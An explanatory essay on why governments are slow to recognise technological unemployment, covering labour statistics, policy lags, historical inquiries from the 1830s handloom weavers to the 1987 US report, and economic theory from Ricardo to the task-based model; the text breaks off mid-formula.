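# Why governments are slow to recognise technological unemployment, and what follows when countries respond separately to AI

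## What technological unemployment is and how policy delay is measured

Technological unemployment is joblessness caused by labour-saving technology. A loom, a telephone exchange or a piece of software takes over work that people did for pay, and some of those people do not find other work. *The Past and Future of Work*, by the economic historians Schneider and Vipond (2023), traces worry about this from Aristotle through David Ricardo and Karl Marx to the present. Governments have generally treated the problem as temporary, and advances in artificial intelligence (AI) have reopened the question of whether they are right. Because countries trade with one another and compete for the same firms, it also matters whether they answer it together or separately.

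The British economist John Maynard Keynes made the term "technological unemployment" famous. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, Keynes (1930) called it a "new disease" and defined it as unemployment that arises when people discover ways to economise on labour faster than they find new uses for it. On this definition, how much unemployment an invention causes depends on how quickly new work appears. Keynes first gave the essay as a talk in 1928, so the idea predates the Great Depression.

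Keynes called technological unemployment "only a temporary phase of maladjustment", but he did not say how many years it would last. His essay looked a century ahead, when he expected living standards in progressive countries to be four to eight times higher. A phase that is short compared with a century can still last most of a working life. It is more useful for policy to call technological unemployment lasting when the displaced workers, or the economy as a whole, do not regain the lost employment within several years.

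Displacement differs from technological unemployment in that it means the loss of particular jobs or tasks to machines, whether or not total employment falls. New technology can offset these losses by restoring demand for labour through lower prices, higher incomes, new investment and new kinds of work, which economists call compensation effects. Schneider and Vipond note that most economists now avoid Keynes's term "technological unemployment" and write of "labour displacement" instead. This matters when dating what a government believed, because an official report may discuss technological unemployment at length without using the term.

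Technological unemployment is usually a form of structural unemployment, in which the jobs on offer no longer match the skills or location of the people who need them. Cyclical unemployment comes from a fall in spending during a recession and shrinks when spending recovers. Frictional unemployment is the short gap while people move between jobs, and it exists even in good years. Skidelsky (2012), in *Labour's Paradise Lost*, points out that Keynes distinguished technological unemployment from the unemployment caused by slumps, and that his *General Theory* of 1936 gave governments the tools to fight slump unemployment.

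Those tools work less well against technological unemployment. OpenStax's textbook chapter *Practical Problems with Discretionary Fiscal Policy* explains that government spending can create jobs in a downturn but cannot replace jobs that will never return, such as many of those that travel agents lost to the internet. Mistaking technological unemployment for cyclical unemployment, or the reverse, is therefore harmful. The two also overlap in practice, because a firm may wait for a recession to install machines that replace workers, and people who spend years out of work in a slump may find their skills out of date.

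### Three claims about lasting job loss

People who argue about whether technological unemployment lasts often mean different things. One claim is that some workers stay out of work or in worse-paid work for the rest of their careers. Another is that some places never recover. The most sweeping is that total employment falls permanently. Each could be true without the others, and the evidence for each is different.

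The best evidence on individual workers comes from census and administrative records, which let researchers trace people whose trade disappeared. One case that Schneider and Vipond review is the automation of telephone switching in the United States in the early 20th century, which pushed operators into lower-paid jobs or out of the labour market. Another is British bootmaking, where Vipond found that mechanisation destroyed about 150,000 jobs and created 142,000. The industry's net loss was only about 8,000 jobs, but the old bootmakers did not move into the new positions. Some may have found work in other trades, but the case shows that total employment in an industry can stay nearly stable while many of its workers lose their jobs.

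The evidence on places is thinner. Schneider and Vipond say only that technological shocks "may have entrenched" geographic disadvantage, and that the long-run effects on families and communities need more research. A related case is hand spinning, which employed as many as one in five British women and children in the late 1700s. Machines eliminated it, little other work replaced it, and the job loss persisted at least into the 1830s. Many later historians of the period looked mainly at male unemployment, which made this loss easy to overlook.

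Over the past two hundred years, new technology has been accompanied by more new jobs than lost ones, according to Schneider and Vipond. *AI and the Economy* (2026) likewise concludes that technology changes the composition of labour demand without necessarily reducing the total, but it leaves open whether AI will follow this pattern. Earlier machines left people with plenty of other work to do, so this history is weaker evidence about a technology that might also do the new work. Even a government that correctly predicts a recovery in total employment can misjudge what will happen to workers in a particular trade, such as the bootmakers.

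### What the statistics measure

Three statistics come up repeatedly in this debate, and they can move in different directions. The definitions of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) serve as an example. In BLS's *Concepts and Definitions (CPS)*, people count as unemployed only if they have no job, are available for work and have actively looked for it in the past four weeks, with an exception for those on temporary layoff. The labour force is the employed plus the unemployed. From these come two ratios:

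- unemployment rate = unemployed ÷ labour force
- employment-to-population ratio = employed ÷ adult population

The adult population here is everyone aged 16 or over who is not in an institution or the armed forces. BLS's *Estimating the US labor share* defines the labour share as workers' compensation divided by economic output over the same period. The remaining income goes to the owners of capital.

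In a hypothetical village of 100 adults, 57 have jobs, 3 are looking for work and 40 are doing neither. Each week, each worker earns $1,000 and the village produces $95,000 worth of goods. A machine then replaces one worker, and output stays the same. The worker searches for a while, concludes that there are no suitable jobs, and stops looking.

| Stage | Employed | Unemployed | Unemployment rate | Rate including discouraged workers | Employment-to-population ratio | Labour share |
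|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the machine | 57 | 3 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 57% | 60.0% |
| Displaced, searching | 56 | 4 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 56% | 58.9% |
| Has stopped searching | 56 | 3 | 5.1% | 6.7% | 56% | 58.9% |
| Over a year without searching | 56 | 3 | 5.1% | 5.1% | 56% | 58.9% |

The unemployment rate rises when a worker is displaced, then falls almost back to where it began when the worker stops looking, although nobody has found a job. The BLS publishes a broader rate, U-4, that includes discouraged workers, who want a job but have stopped looking because they think there is none for them. Discouraged workers must have searched within the past 12 months, so U-4 also stops counting the displaced worker after a year without searching. After that, only the employment-to-population ratio and the labour share still reflect the change.

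The labour share also reflects wage losses that unemployment and employment do not measure. If the worker had found a new job at half the old wage, unemployment and employment would both have returned to their starting values, but the labour share would have stayed below 60%.

In the United States, the share of adults in work stayed low for years after the financial crisis, even as the unemployment rate fell steadily. The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of the Employment-Population Ratio* (2015) reports that the ratio fell from 62.9% in November 2007 to about 58.5% in October 2009, then stayed within 0.3 percentage points of that level until March 2014. This was partly because older people were retiring and younger people were staying longer in education. Among people aged 25 to 54, the ratio had regained more than half of its loss by April 2015, compared with less than a quarter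 for all adults. The ratio therefore needs to be adjusted for age before it can serve as a sign of trouble, and even then it doesn't show the cause.

### The steps between a change and a policy

Suppose insurance companies begin to replace claims clerks with software. Before government policy can help the clerks, somebody has to detect that fewer of them have jobs, and then attribute the fall to software rather than to a recession, foreign competition or a bad year for insurers. Ministers must next accept that the loss may last, since otherwise waiting would be sensible. They then have to decide what to do, and officials have to carry out the decision.

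The first three steps make up the recognition lag, the time between a change in the economy and a government's acceptance of the change and its cause. The last two make up the response lag, the time between that acceptance and a policy that takes effect. The distinction comes from the study of recessions. Milton Friedman's 1948 article *Monetary and Fiscal Framework for Economic Stability* divided the delay in any policy into three intervals: from need to recognition, from recognition to action, and from action to its economic effects. Friedman's last interval begins roughly where the response lag ends. A retraining scheme, for example, can open years before anyone knows whether it works.

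Even an ordinary recession takes time to detect. In the United States, a committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation, sets the semi-official dates. According to NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure*, the committee has taken 4 to 12 months to announce that a downturn had begun, and 8 to 21 months to announce that one had ended. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement December 1, 2008* (2008) placed the start of the recession in December 2007, a year earlier. Payroll employment had fallen every month since, but one of the two main measures of national output had risen in the first half of 2008. The committee deliberately waits until it can rule out doubt, and a government can act sooner. Still, the committee only has to date a broad decline, not find its cause.

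Technological job loss is hard to detect because it may be small at first and concentrated in a few occupations. The US household survey reaches about 60,000 households a month. According to BLS's *How the Government Measures Unemployment*, there is a 90% chance that the survey's estimate of total unemployment is within about 300,000 of the true number. If a technology put 150,000 people out of work, the increase could fall within that margin of error in any one month.

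*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) separates employment in existing US firms from employment in firms that enter later, and argues that job losses appear before job creation. In its data, groups of firms that started between 1978 and 1993 kept about 80% of their initial employment over their first five years, so much of the growth outside the older firms came from successive new groups. Anyone who looks early will see the losses but miss the jobs in companies that do not yet exist. This gives governments a respectable reason to wait, but they will respond late if the new jobs never come.

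A count of lost jobs does not show whether technology caused the losses. Researchers often compare occupations by AI exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. Exposure does not measure jobs lost, because a highly exposed occupation may grow if its services become cheaper and customers buy more of them. It is also hard to judge whether losses will last, and employment can stay low for years for reasons that have little to do with machines. After the 2007–2009 recession, which began in finance and housing, US payroll employment did not pass its earlier peak until May 2014, according to the NBER.

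Friedman observed that the recognition lag is zero for automatic measures, such as unemployment payments that rise whenever more people lose their jobs. The government does not have to determine why people lost their jobs before they can claim benefits. But benefits commonly run out, so they suit a temporary loss better than a lasting one. For discretionary measures, which somebody has to choose, Friedman thought central-bank purchases could start fastest, tax changes more slowly and new spending programmes slowest. Retraining and public employment schemes are spending programmes, so they belong to the slowest group.

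Measuring either lag requires a rule for when it ends. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), which deals with AI in robots and other physical machines, counts the delay until an institution can address the consequences, so public statements and preliminary consultations do not end it. That is a sound rule for the response lag. The recognition lag may end when a minister acknowledges both the job loss and its cause in a speech. The start of the lag is harder to date because it usually becomes clear only in hindsight. If no lasting job loss occurred, a government that dismissed the warnings was not slow, because there was nothing to recognise.

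### When countries act separately

Responses are uncoordinated when countries act at different dates, choose different instruments or adopt rules that do not fit together. The lags described above make different dates almost inevitable, because countries adopt technology at different speeds and collect different statistics. Governments can choose different instruments even when they agree on the diagnosis. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of 33 parliaments, sorts political responses to AI and work into income protection, investment in skills, and conditions on the technology, which range from a stronger voice for workers to moratoria and robot taxes. Parties may also try to speed up adoption. Keynes remarked in 1930 that countries not at the forefront of progress were suffering relatively, and a government that shares this view may fear falling behind more than it fears displacement.

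Mismatched national rules are easiest to see in taxation. An automation tax is any tax on replacing workers with machines or on using AI, including taxes on robots, computing power and tokens (the small units of text that AI models process). If one country charges it where the computers are and another where the customer lives, some services will be taxed twice and others not at all. A destination-based tax applies where the buyer is, so a seller cannot avoid it by relocating. Taxes on mobile firms and profits encourage tax competition, in which countries set lower rates than they would otherwise choose to attract or keep them. The global minimum tax, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development brokered and calls Pillar Two, limits this by requiring large multinationals to pay at least 15% on their profits in each country.

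Actors that can choose among countries or put pressure on them are best placed to profit from such differences. A multinational firm can practise regulatory arbitrage, arranging its business across borders so that the most favourable rules apply. A dominant state can use access to its market, or the threat of tariffs, to discourage others from taxing its companies. A firm that controls the leading AI systems, or the government with authority over it, can decide which countries get access and on what terms. One country may host the firms, tax their profits and defend them abroad, while some of the job losses occur in other countries.

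These questions require several kinds of evidence. Official inquiries can establish what governments believed and when, and economic theory can identify the conditions under which job loss would last. Studies of past automation measure how long workers and places took to recover, while current employment data can show whether something similar has begun. Surveys record what voters, economists and politicians think is causing job losses. Comparisons between countries help to separate the effects of policy from those of technology. Models of policy competition predict what governments would do under stated assumptions, and documented cases show whether firms or states have exploited gaps between national policies.

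## What official inquiries concluded, 1834 to 1987

Governments have investigated machines and unemployment many times, and the inquiries left a record of what officials believed and when. One common reading is that officials repeatedly ignored a real harm. Another is that they were right that total employment would hold up, and that each false alarm gave them reason to discount the next. Both can be partly true, because the first is mostly about particular workers and the second is about the whole economy.

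### The handloom weavers

Handloom weavers made cloth on hand-operated looms, mostly at home, until steam-powered looms in factories took over the work. Their troubles began before the machines were common, and in 1808 they asked Parliament for a legal minimum wage. According to *The Industrial Revolution*, an older economic history, a select committee took evidence and rejected the idea as impractical and likely to worsen the distress.

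In *The Plight of the Handloom Weavers*, another group of MPs, the Select Committee on Emigration from the United Kingdom (1827), had already identified the change from hand looms to power looms as a cause of distress in the manufacturing districts. It called the change "in gradual but certain progress" and proposed £75,000 to help people emigrate.

The weavers kept petitioning, and in 1834 the House of Commons appointed a select committee on their condition. In March 1835 the MP John Maxwell moved to reappoint it, with a petition from 12,000 weavers in Perth, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. The committee's evidence filled three large volumes. In a later debate, recorded in Hansard's *Hand-loom Weavers*, Maxwell described a witness who earned 26 or 27 shillings a week in 1797, enough to buy 281 pounds of flour. By 1834 he worked two hours a day longer for 5 shillings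 and sixpence, which bought 81 pounds.

The committee gave five causes for the distress, with machinery first. The others were wartime taxes, changes to the currency that made those taxes heavier, exports of British yarn to foreign competitors, and competition among employers with low profits. Its remedy was a minimum wage, and Maxwell asked the House for permission to introduce a bill.

Charles Poulett Thomson, the minister responsible for trade, opposed the bill but did not dispute that the weavers were suffering. He argued that a minimum wage could not cure any of the five causes, that wage regulation would spread to every trade, and that the weavers would be hurt most. Maxwell had already addressed the usual suggestion that weavers find other work. He said that farming had too many workers and that other trades kept newcomers out to protect their wages. Another MP pointed out that Parliament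 had just voted £20 million to compensate slave owners in the West Indies, and offered to second a grant of the same size for the weavers. Parliament enacted neither the grant nor the minimum wage.

A royal commission followed in 1837 and reported in 1841. Hansard records that, before it reported, MPs moved that the House should either raise the weavers' wages or cut the taxes on their necessities. The commission's inquiry favoured a different approach. *The Industrial Revolution* quotes a commissioner's view that the weavers' best friends were those who would help them move into other work.

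Some evidence supported this advice. According to the same history, the distress fell on people who wove at home, while weavers who used hand looms inside factories had little to complain of and apparently found jobs as power looms arrived. But home weavers valued control over their hours and were very reluctant to leave the trade, even when their earnings were low. The number of cotton handloom weavers fell from more than 200,000 around 1830 to a few thousand by the early 1860s, although the cotton industry kept growing.

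The economist Carl Benedikt Frey writes in *Learning From Automation Anxiety of the Past*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, that British output per worker rose 46% between 1770 and 1840, while real wages for poorer workers stagnated or fell. New and better-paid jobs ended the stagnation in the 1840s, about when the royal commission finished. Frey thinks workers failed to stop the machines because they lacked political power; most weavers could not vote.

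The government recognised the weavers' problem fairly quickly, though the case is often told as one of official blindness. MPs had named the power loom as a cause by 1827, and the minister accepted in 1835 that the distress was real. The government refused to act because it believed the proposed remedy would make matters worse. It may also have found that belief convenient, and we cannot tell from the debates how much each motive counted.

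### From the Depression to retraining

Schneider and Vipond point out that fears of permanent technological unemployment recurred in the 20th century, most notably in the 1930s. In 1935 the Works Progress Administration (WPA), the US agency that ran New Deal job schemes, started a National Research Project on industrial techniques and re-employment. Its staff, under the economist David Weintraub, measured output per worker industry by industry. They concluded that production would have to rise well above its 1929 level before unemployment could return to its 1929 level, because each worker now produced more and the workforce had grown.

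Congress created the Temporary National Economic Committee in 1938 to study concentrated economic power. At the committee's 1940 hearings on technology, executives and union leaders disagreed about whether machines created more work than they destroyed. War production soon overtook both inquiries. US unemployment fell from about 15% in 1940 to just over 1% in 1944, partly because millions of people joined the armed forces. Weintraub's arithmetic was sound, but the pessimists had not foreseen how far demand could rise.

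Senator Joseph O'Mahoney, who had chaired the 1938 committee, sat on the congressional subcommittee that investigated automation in 1955. The Joint Committee on the Economic Report's *Automation and Technological Change* (1955) presents the results of the investigation, in which the subcommittee heard more than twenty witnesses over nine days and looked at six examples, including metalworking, chemicals and office work. The best-known pessimist was Walter Reuther, president of the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a federation of unions. Time's *Automation* reported his example of an engine-block line on which 41 workers did a job that had taken 117, and his warning of mass unemployment if the government did not plan.

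The subcommittee did not dismiss such warnings. It wrote that it might be wrong to treat automation as "more of the same", and that policy should look three to five years ahead or longer. It expected most new jobs to come from services around new products, such as television repair and petrol stations. It thought it unwise to rely on the factories making those products to absorb displaced workers, because they would be highly automated themselves. It also noted that automation was arriving at a time of high employment, and that a recession could make the adjustment much more painful. Even so, it called its own recommendations modest.

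The United States had recessions in 1958 and 1960. The Conversable Economist blog post *Automation and Job Loss* (2014) reports that unemployment reached 7.1% in May 1961. That month President John F. Kennedy asked Congress for a programme to train several hundred thousand workers over four years, especially in areas with chronic unemployment "as a result of technological factors". Three months earlier, a magazine article had conceded that nobody had separated the jobs lost to automation from those lost to the general drop in business.

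Congress passed the Manpower Development and Training Act in March 1962, ten months after Kennedy's request, which was quick for discretionary policy. Kennedy had accepted a technological cause before anyone had shown that technology was behind the national rise in unemployment. As the labour market improved, the programme turned from displaced workers towards disadvantaged young people. The national commission that reported on automation in 1966 said cost-benefit studies had found that the programme's economic returns alone covered its costs.

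### The Triple Revolution

The fullest statement of the pessimistic case came from outside government, in a memorandum that the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) sent to President Lyndon Johnson in March of that year. Its signatories included the chemist Linus Pauling, the writer Michael Harrington and the economist Gunnar Myrdal, who agreed with it broadly, "though not entirely so". The three revolutions it described were in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines.

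The signatories argued that cybernated production could supply almost unlimited goods with less and less labour. But most people receive an income only through a job. Workers who lose their jobs buy less, so machines stand idle and other workers lose their jobs too. They thought the usual remedy, stimulating demand, would become harder to apply each year. The signatories concluded that society should separate income from work and give every person and family an adequate income as a right.

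The Triple Revolution (1964) reported that output per hour had grown by more than 3.5% a year since 1960, above the post-war average, while unemployment had stayed at or above 5.5%. It estimated that more than 8 million people wanted work but had none, twice the official count, which missed many who had given up looking. This was a fair criticism of the unemployment rate, but the paper's claim about job creation was weaker. It attributed only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million jobs created between 1957 and 1962 to private industry "through its own efforts", without explaining how it had separated these from the rest. From this it predicted that the private sector would probably not create a significant number of jobs in the coming years.

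For the transition, "The Triple Revolution" proposed federal programmes to train another 100,000 teachers a year, at least $2 billion a year of public works, and up to a million low-cost homes a year. It also proposed that the government use its licensing power to regulate the speed of cybernation. Two signatories, Robert Theobald and James Boggs, objected that such measures suited the old economy of scarcity, because machines would take the new conventional jobs too.

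Within weeks, a White House assistant counsel replied with a list of what Johnson was already doing, which included asking Congress for a commission on technological change. The memorandum therefore did not cause the official inquiry. Its signatories had mentioned the planned commission in their covering letter and said it would not be enough.

### The 1966 commission

The Senate Subcommittee on Employment and Manpower held a hearing on the proposed commission in July 1964 (*Nation's Manpower Revolution*, 1964). Johnson signed the law creating it in August, when unemployment was 5.1%. McGee's *Confronting Automation* describes an "automation panic" in the press and the public at the time, and interest groups that demanded action but disagreed about what it should be.

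The National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress had fourteen members, including Reuther and two other union leaders, the heads of several technology companies, the civil rights leader Whitney Young and the economist Robert Solow. It met every month from January 1965, heard many witnesses and ordered studies from outside experts. Its report, *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), rejected both the idea that productivity was about to make employment obsolete and the complacent view that technology caused no serious problems.

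On total employment, the commission relied on a piece of arithmetic. Output must grow fast enough to employ both the people whose work machines have taken over and the people entering the labour force:

- output growth needed to keep unemployment steady = growth in output per hour + growth in the labour force − yearly fall in hours per worker

The commission expected output per hour to grow by 2.8% a year and the labour force by 1.9% in the following years. Hours had been falling by 0.3% to 0.4% a year. The economy therefore had to grow by more than 4% a year to keep unemployment from rising, although it had rarely grown by more than 3.5% for long. In the late 1950s productivity and the labour force had grown unusually fast while output grew slowly, and unemployment had risen.

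This calculation cannot show whether demand or productivity was to blame, because unemployment in the 1950s would have been lower if demand had grown faster or if productivity had grown more slowly. The commission acknowledged that "arithmetic is not enough", and blamed demand because governments could raise it without giving up higher living standards. Its conclusion that technology eliminates "jobs, not work" was partly a judgement about what policy should change.

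The recovery after the tax cuts of early 1964 was also strong, direct evidence against the Triple Revolution's claim that demand could no longer restore employment. Unemployment fell from 5.4% to about 4% while technology continued to advance. If machines had made less educated workers unemployable, those workers should have gained little from the recovery, but they gained most. In 1965 unemployment fell from 7.6% to 5.9% among people with eight years of schooling or less, and from 1.5% to 1.4% among college graduates. The commission pictured the labour market as a queue, in which employers start with the applicants they prefer and reach further back as demand rises. The Vietnam War was also adding to demand by then, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the tax cuts.

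The commission found more support for the pessimists when it looked at particular groups. The number of farm owners and workers had fallen from 8.2 million in 1947 to 4.8 million in 1964, and many of those who left had "exchanged rural poverty for an urban ghetto". Coal mining had lost 46% of its jobs in seven years. The commission warned that if non-white workers kept the same share of each occupation, their unemployment rate in 1975 would be more than five times the overall rate.

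### What became of the proposals

The commission disagreed with the Triple Revolution's diagnosis but recommended some similar measures. It proposed that the government act as employer of last resort, starting with about $2 billion for 500,000 public service jobs and expanding over five years. It also wanted a minimum family income, and asked Congress to study a negative income tax, under which the tax authorities would pay families whose income fell below a set level. Estimates of the cost ran from $2 billion a year to over $20 billion. The Triple Revolution had called for a guaranteed income on the grounds that jobs were disappearing, whereas the commission wanted one because some people could not work and the country could now afford to support them.

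Congress adopted neither proposal in full. It began funding public service jobs in 1971, in response to a later recession, expanded them to about 750,000 in 1978, and ended the programme in the early 1980s. President Richard Nixon's plan for a family income floor passed the House of Representatives twice but failed in the Senate. Congress did create a national income floor for elderly, blind and disabled people in 1972, and a tax credit for low-paid working parents in 1975. Able-bodied workers displaced by machines still had no guaranteed income after their unemployment benefits ran out. The blog Conversable Economist called the commission's description of the problem quite modern, but its recommendations "fairly extreme" by the standards of 2014.

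Employment was strong at first, and unemployment averaged 3.5% in 1969. The commission had published a projection that 88.7 million people would be in work in 1975, assuming 3% unemployment. About 86 million people had jobs that year, and unemployment was 8.5%, in a recession that followed a sharp rise in oil prices. The forecast of plentiful jobs was much closer than the Triple Revolution's forecast of almost none, but the assumption that governments would keep demand high was too optimistic.

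### Microelectronics and the 1987 report

The next round of inquiries dealt with the microchip. In France, President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing commissioned two senior officials, Simon Nora and Alain Minc, to study the computerisation of society. In their 1978 report, they warned that computers could remove up to 30% of jobs in banking and insurance within ten years. They still wanted France to computerise quickly, because they feared it would otherwise lose markets to foreign competitors and depend on the American company IBM for its networks. Bank staffing did not fall over the decade on the scale they had warned of.

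Britain's Central Policy Review Staff, a unit that advised the cabinet, reported on microelectronics in the same year. It was less worried about jobs and saw more danger in adopting the technology too slowly. The government then subsidised the technology's spread. In both countries, fear of falling behind mattered more than fear of job displacement.

Unemployment rose sharply in both countries soon afterwards. In Britain it went from between 5% and 6% in 1978 to nearly 12% in 1984. Economists have mostly blamed recession, tight monetary policy and the decline of older industries, and few have blamed microchips. The alarm about chips was exaggerated, but anyone who took the reports' calm forecasts as a promise about jobs would have been badly misled.

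In 1987 a panel of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, published *Technology and Employment*. The panel concluded that new technology would contribute to growth in jobs and wages, although some workers would have to change occupation. It recommended more help for displaced workers and advance notice of plant closures. In 1988 Congress required large employers to give 60 days' notice of closures and mass layoffs, after years of campaigning by unions. Total US employment grew strongly in the 1990s.

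### Ignored harm or false alarms?

None of these inquiries denied that machines hurt some workers. Officials recorded the harm but usually did much less than their own evidence seemed to call for. In the clearest case, a committee identified what was harming the weavers and proposed a remedy, which the government refused. The 1955 subcommittee described the plight of middle-aged workers but made only modest recommendations. The retraining act of 1962 is the main exception.

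The second reading fits the forecasts of total employment better. The 1966 commission and the 1987 panel expected technology to leave plenty of work, and both were right for the periods they considered. The 1930s inquiries were more pessimistic, and wartime demand proved them wrong.

It is harder to show that each false alarm made officials discount the next. The 1966 commission knew that earlier generations had worried about "persistent technological unemployment", but it based its conclusion mainly on recent data. The clearest example of such discounting comes from outside government. Conversable Economist calls the fears of the early 1960s unfounded and describes citing the commission to people who think new technology is about to destroy American jobs.

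Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough estimate of how much past false alarms should count. If an event did not happen in *n* similar cases, the rule puts its chance in the next case at 1/(*n* + 2). Suppose the alarms of the 1830s, the 1930s, the 1950s and 1960s, and the late 1970s were all wrong about total employment. The chance that the next one is real would then be one in six, which justifies doubt but is far too high to justify ignoring the warning. The rule assumes that the next technology resembles the earlier ones, which people dispute.

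Warnings about technological unemployment may have been less mistaken than the timing of inquiries makes them look. Governments usually set up inquiries when unemployment is high, and high unemployment tends to fall over the next few years, whatever caused it. Between the law that created the 1966 commission and its report, unemployment fell from 5.1% to 4%. That fall could have hidden slower, lasting damage from machines.

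Protest also affects which harms reach the record. The weavers had petitions and friendly MPs, and they left three volumes of testimony. Hand spinners, mostly women and children, left nothing comparable. Even a well-documented inquiry may include no testimony from the people it concerns. The 1955 subcommittee listed executives, union officers, public officials and experts as witnesses, but no displaced workers.

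Governments also choose an inquiry's members. Thomas Watson, the head of IBM, sat on the 1966 commission but dissociated himself from any recommendation about computers, because his company sold them. The three union leaders complained in a published comment that the report lacked urgency. Two company executives complained that it gave technology too little credit. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books in December 1966 thought that the commission had put agreement above everything else. The reviewer also accused it of carefully avoiding the term "technological unemployment", though the term does appear once in the chapter on the subject.

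The same reviewer imagined a national commission on the employment of horses in 1907, when cars had only just appeared. Its staff would have seen the number of working horses rising steadily and projected further growth. They might have expected more jobs for horses in farming too, because tractors had not yet arrived. The number of horses peaked around 1910 and then collapsed. The reviewer did not predict the same for people, who can vote for a share of what machines produce. But the 1966 commission had a mandate to look only ten years ahead, and it judged that most of the major discoveries likely to matter in that time were already at a recognisable stage of commercial development.

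## What economic theory says about lasting unemployment

Once cars and tractors were cheap enough, horses could not regain their work, however cheap they became. Economists have usually assumed that people are less at risk of this, because the money that machines save pays for new kinds of work. The 1966 commission relied on this assumption when it expressed confidence that governments could keep unemployment down by raising demand. The assumption has held for long periods, but it depends on conditions that economists can state fairly precisely.

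### The compensation argument

David Ricardo accepted the assumption for most of his career. In *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, he summarised his earlier reasoning with the example of a machine that lets the same workers make four times as many stockings. Demand for stockings only doubles, so half the stocking makers lose their jobs.

In theory, the money saved by the machine creates work elsewhere. Suppose 100 workers earn £1 a week each making stockings, labour is the only cost, and customers spend £100 a week on stockings. After the machine arrives, competition pushes the price down to a quarter of its old level, and customers buy twice as many stockings for £50. Fifty workers lose a total of £50 a week in wages, and customers have £50 left over. If customers spend it on other goods, the makers of those goods need more workers. If they save it, banks can lend it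 to firms that want to build or buy equipment, which also takes labour. If the manufacturer keeps the price high, the saving becomes profit, which the owner spends or invests.

The argument can fail at several points. Customers may buy things that take little labour to make. In a slump, firms may not want to borrow what households save. The stocking makers may be unable to do the new work, or live too far from it. Even when every step works, the new jobs can come years after the old ones have gone.

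The amount of work in an economy is not fixed, so a machine that does one person's work need not leave one more person unemployed. Economists call the belief that it must the "lump of labour" fallacy, and often cite it in answer to fears about machines. British farms employed 3.2 million people in 1860 and employ about 380,000 now, yet most of the workforce has a job. But growth in the amount of work does not rule out lasting unemployment, because machines can do most of the additional work, however much there is.

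The 1966 commission applied the compensation argument to a whole economy. Its formula required growth of just over 4% a year, which a government could reasonably hope to reach. If output per hour rose by 10% a year, the arithmetic would still be correct, but the required growth would be about 11.5%, which is too high to be reassuring.

### Ricardo's machine

Ricardo had assumed that anything that raised a country's net income, meaning profits and rents, would also raise its gross income, the total output from which workers are paid. In "On Machinery", a chapter he added to the third edition of his book in 1821, he argued that net income could rise while gross income fell.

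His example is a capitalist who produces food and other necessaries with a capital of £20,000. Of this, £7,000 is fixed capital, such as buildings and tools, and £13,000 is circulating capital, which pays the workers. Profit is 10%, or £2,000 a year, and the capitalist consumes all of it. One year he has half his workers build a machine while the other half produce necessaries as usual.

| | Before | While building the machine | Afterwards |
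|---|---|---|---|
| Wages paid | £13,000 | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Necessaries produced | £15,000 | £7,500 | £7,500 |
| Profit | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |

In Ricardo's example, a capitalist has some of his workers spend a year building a machine. At the end of the year he has £7,000 of buildings and tools, a machine worth £7,500 and necessities worth £7,500. After he consumes his £2,000 profit, his capital is still £20,000, but only £5,500 of it is available for wages, so he can employ fewer than half as many people as before. He loses nothing, and he gains if the machine makes the goods he buys cheaper. Ricardo concluded that workers' belief that machinery often harms them "is not founded on prejudice and error".

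He added several qualifications. Cheaper goods would let capitalists save more, and their savings would eventually employ people again. If the machine raised output enough, nobody would have to lose work. Inventions also arrive gradually, so they mostly affect how people invest new savings and seldom take money from existing wages.

Ricardo thought the recovery would come soon, but his own figures suggest it could take years. If the capitalist saves half his profit, his capital grows by 5% a year. If he spends all the new capital on wages, he can pay £13,000 in wages again after about seven years. If he divides it between equipment and wages in the same proportions as his existing capital, he needs about 18 years. Ricardo expected a growing share of new capital to go into machinery, which would lengthen the wait.

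The example assumes that employers pay wages out of a stock of goods set aside in advance, an idea later economists largely abandoned. A country can also import food or borrow while it builds machines. Another of Ricardo's cases avoids some of these problems. A farmer with 100 men finds that the food for 50 of them could instead feed horses, which would yield more produce. Total output rises, but the farmer needs fewer men, and some of them have no work unless his income grows enough for him to employ them as well.

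Ricardo still opposed discouraging machinery. He argued that if a state did so, owners would move their capital abroad, and it would no longer employ anyone at home. This argument is about competition between countries and does not depend on machines being good for workers.

### Models without displacement

Ricardo's chapter had little influence on 20th-century economic models. Susskind (2021) argues in *Technological Unemployment* that the assumptions of the standard models ruled out technological unemployment, because economists had designed the models to explain other things.

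The basic tool was the production function, an equation that gives a country's output from its labour and capital. In this equation, technology could make labour more productive, capital more productive, or both, but the equation could not represent a machine taking over a task. Robert Solow, a member of the 1966 commission, had based his well-known 1956 growth model on such a function and had also assumed full employment.

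Later in the century, economists tried to explain why graduates' wages were rising faster than other people's even as the number of graduates grew. They divided labour into high-skilled and low-skilled, and assumed that new technology raised demand for skill. In the standard version of this model, technology can widen the wage gap, but it cannot lower less skilled workers' wages in absolute terms. The wages of Americans without a degree did fall, so the model left out something important.

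In 2003 David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane divided jobs into tasks that machines could take over one by one. They thought machines could do only routine tasks, for which a person could write down the rules. This explained why middle-paid office and factory jobs were shrinking while both well-paid and low-paid work grew. It also implied that machines would remain unable to do plenty of non-routine work. Machines later began to learn from examples. Susskind describes a Stanford system that learned to identify skin cancer from about 130,000 past cases, without anyone writing down how a dermatologist does it.

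Susskind's history matters for judging governments because, for decades, an adviser who consulted the standard models would have found no way for technology to reduce total demand for labour. The models could not have shown such a reduction, so its absence from their results was not evidence against the pessimists, although it looked like it.

### The task-based model

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed a model in which technology can either raise or lower demand for labour. They summarise it in *Artificial Intelligence, Automation and Work* (2018). Production consists of many tasks, and firms give each task to whichever of people or machines can do it more cheaply. In the simplest version, every task accounts for an equal share of spending, so:

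- *WL* = *hY*

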